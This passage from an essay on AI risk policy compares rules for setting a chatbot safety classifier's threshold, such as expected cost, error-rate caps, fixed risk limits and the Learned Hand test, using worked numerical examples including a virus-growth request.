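Capping the share of attacks that are missed protects strangers, while capping the share of honest requests that are flagged protects users. If attackers find a better disguise, a developer with a cap on misses has to tighten the threshold, which flags more honest requests. Under a cap on false positives, the threshold doesn't change and more attacks get through. A tenfold rise in the number of attackers wouldn't change the threshold under either rule, because both caps are percentages. The expected-cost rule would tighten it, since every suspicious request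 would then be more likely to come from an attacker.

A developer can also cap both error rates by letting the classifier leave doubtful cases undecided. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) develops this approach after showing that a cap on one error rate can leave the other large. In a chatbot, the undecided requests could go to a weaker model or trigger an identity check. The error rates then cover only the decided requests, so the developer should also report how many requests the classifier left undecided.

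### A limit that benefits can't override

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses limits on the risk itself. For example, a model might be allowed to raise the chance of criminals using it to cause a given amount of damage by no more than a set number of percentage points. People can weigh benefits when they set the limit but not when they apply it, so a very useful model doesn't get an exception. Because risk estimates are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want such limits to inform release decisions, not determine them.

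Other industries have limits of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per hour of flying. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these two levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

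AI developers have mostly avoided such numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 3% for how well it defined the company's risk tolerance, because it used terms like "severe harm" and "acceptable" without defining them. The evaluation argues that the company should state its current tolerance, since it will act on one anyway. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) makes the same criticism of "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the help a model gives to someone building a biological weapon.

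Suppose a regulator decides that the chatbot may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year. At its current setting, the chatbot misses one harmful request a month. If each miss has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, the yearly risk is 1.2 in 10,000, which is over the limit. The developer must tighten the setting, even if this raises wrongful blocks from 500,000 to about 600,000 a month and no matter how valuable those requests were.

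But if each miss had a 1 in a million chance of causing a disaster, the developer could loosen the threshold until it blocked only about 22,000 harmless requests. With the limit, the developer doesn't have to put a price on a disaster, but still has to guess how likely one is.

### The Learned Hand test

In January 1944 a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York harbour and drifted into a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier, so nobody was on board to notice the leak.

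Under Judge Learned Hand's Second Circuit opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge owner is negligent for failing to take adequate precautions if their burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) times the size of the injury (L), or B < P × L. The court decided that the barge in the case should have had somebody on board during daylight working hours, so its owner recovered only two-thirds of the damage caused by the sinking.

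For a single request, this is the expected-cost rule with the honest user's expected loss as the burden. The main difference is that a court applies it after the harm. The victim has to show which precaution the developer left out and how likely and serious the harm was, and the developer can argue that the precaution was too burdensome. Hand counted more than the owner's money, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". A court could similarly count what users lose under a stricter classifier.

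Economists usually apply the test to each additional precaution. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that this differs somewhat from the test Hand used. The difference matters for classifiers. If a miss costs $100,000 and a wrongful block costs $1, the chatbot's classifier averts $9.9 million of harm a month for $500,000, so it passes the test as a whole. But the last increase in strictness blocked 395,000 more harmless requests, at a cost of $395,000, to avert $240,000 of harm, so the classifier is too strict.

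Negligence law pushes developers mainly towards stricter safeguards, because victims of an attack can sue, but a researcher usually has little to sue over when a model wrongly refuses to answer a question.

| Rule | Who supplies which number | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | Users estimate the cost of a false positive, security or health experts the cost of a miss, and the developer the probabilities | Nobody by design, but a high estimate for misses favours strangers and a low one favours users |
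| Cap on misses | A regulator, or someone else who speaks for possible victims, sets the cap | Strangers |
| Cap on false positives | The developer or its customers set the cap | Users |
| Fixed risk limit | A regulator sets the limit and the developer estimates the risk | Strangers, until the risk is below the limit |
| Learned Hand test | Victims give evidence of probability and injury, and the developer of the burden | Victims who can prove their case |

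### Objections to a single scale

The expected-cost rule and the Learned Hand test put harm and lost usefulness on one scale. Critics object that this works badly for catastrophes. An insurer can average many small losses, but the years without a pandemic don't make up for one. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to dangerous, highly uncertain situations and to harms that nobody can quantify.

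They describe an alternative called Robust Decision Making, which compares options across many possible futures without relying on a single best guess. The table does this for the three chatbot settings from the expected-cost rule, again with wrongful blocks at $1 each. It shows the total cost of both errors per month:

| Harmless requests blocked | If a miss costs $1,000 | If it costs $100,000 | If it costs $10 million |
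|---|---|---|---|
| 5,700 | $0.02 million | $1.5 million | $149 million |
| 175,000 | $0.2 million | $0.4 million | $24 million |
| 2.4 million | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | $4.1 million |

The strictest setting is at most about $2.4 million worse than the best choice, while the loosest could be $145 million worse. A developer that can't tell which column is right therefore has a good reason to be strict, which supports a wide safety margin in biology. But if nobody believes the last column, the middle setting becomes the safest choice, so whoever picks the futures has a lot of influence over the result.

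Even with a fixed limit, the developer still has to estimate the chance of a disaster. For catastrophic risks, a cap on the classifier's misses has a practical advantage because outsiders can at least test whether the classifier meets it.

Another objection is that the people who benefit are often not the people who are harmed. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk may be acceptable if the same organisation has reduced risk by at least as much elsewhere. Suppose a model helps hospitals prevent ten cyberattacks and helps criminals attack three hospitals. There are fewer attacks overall, but patients at those three hospitals could fairly ask why they should suffer for everyone else's safety.

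One reply is that refusing the trade would leave the patients at ten other hospitals worse off, and they didn't agree to that either. Strangers can lose from both errors, since wrongly blocking a vaccine researcher also hurts other people who need the vaccine. This reply is good when nobody knows in advance who will be harmed, but weaker when the same group keeps losing, such as small hospitals that can't afford security staff. A rule could then give extra weight to harm to that group, or require the developer to compensate it.

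The objection about self-interest is harder to answer. If reasonable estimates of C<sub>miss</sub> differ by a factor of 10,000, a developer can pick a low one and justify almost any threshold without lying. Users want to exaggerate how much they lose from a refusal, and an official who fears blame may choose the highest estimate of harm.

Rules that don't use prices only partly help, because a developer applying a fixed limit can still understate the risk. It would be better for the developer to report its error rates, users to report their losses, and someone with no stake in sales to estimate the harm. Aviation already does part of this. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

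### One biology request under two rules

Suppose a user asks for help adapting a laboratory method so that a virus grows faster in human cells. Vaccine developers need large amounts of virus, but so might somebody planning an attack. The developer makes these estimates:

- One in 100,000 such requests comes from an attacker.
- An answer gives an attacker a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an outbreak.
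- An outbreak would do $100 billion of damage.
- A refusal costs an honest researcher $500.

A miss therefore costs $10 million on average, and the expected-cost rule gives a threshold of about 1 in 20,000. The probability that the request is harmful is a fifth of that threshold, so the developer should answer it. If 20,000 people a year ask for this kind of help, answering them all saves researchers $10 million and causes $2 million in expected damage.

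Suppose instead that a regulator has set a fixed limit under which no category of request may add more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of an outbreak per year. Each answer adds a one in a billion chance, so 20,000 answers add 1 in 50,000, which is twice the limit. The developer has to stop answering at least half of these requests, even though the expected benefit is five times the expected harm.

The two rules would agree if the facts were different. If an outbreak would do $1 trillion of damage, both would stop the developer from answering every request. If an identity check kept out 90% of the attackers, the added risk would fall to 1 in 500,000, and both would let the developer answer everyone who passed it.

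The effect of the fixed limit also depends on how the regulator defines a category. If the developer could split these requests into two categories of 10,000, one for each of two families of virus, each category would add a risk of exactly 1 in 100,000 and meet the limit. The developer could then answer all 20,000 requests, although the total danger would be unchanged. To prevent this, the regulator would have to limit the model's total risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' own frameworks often don't explain how to add risks together.
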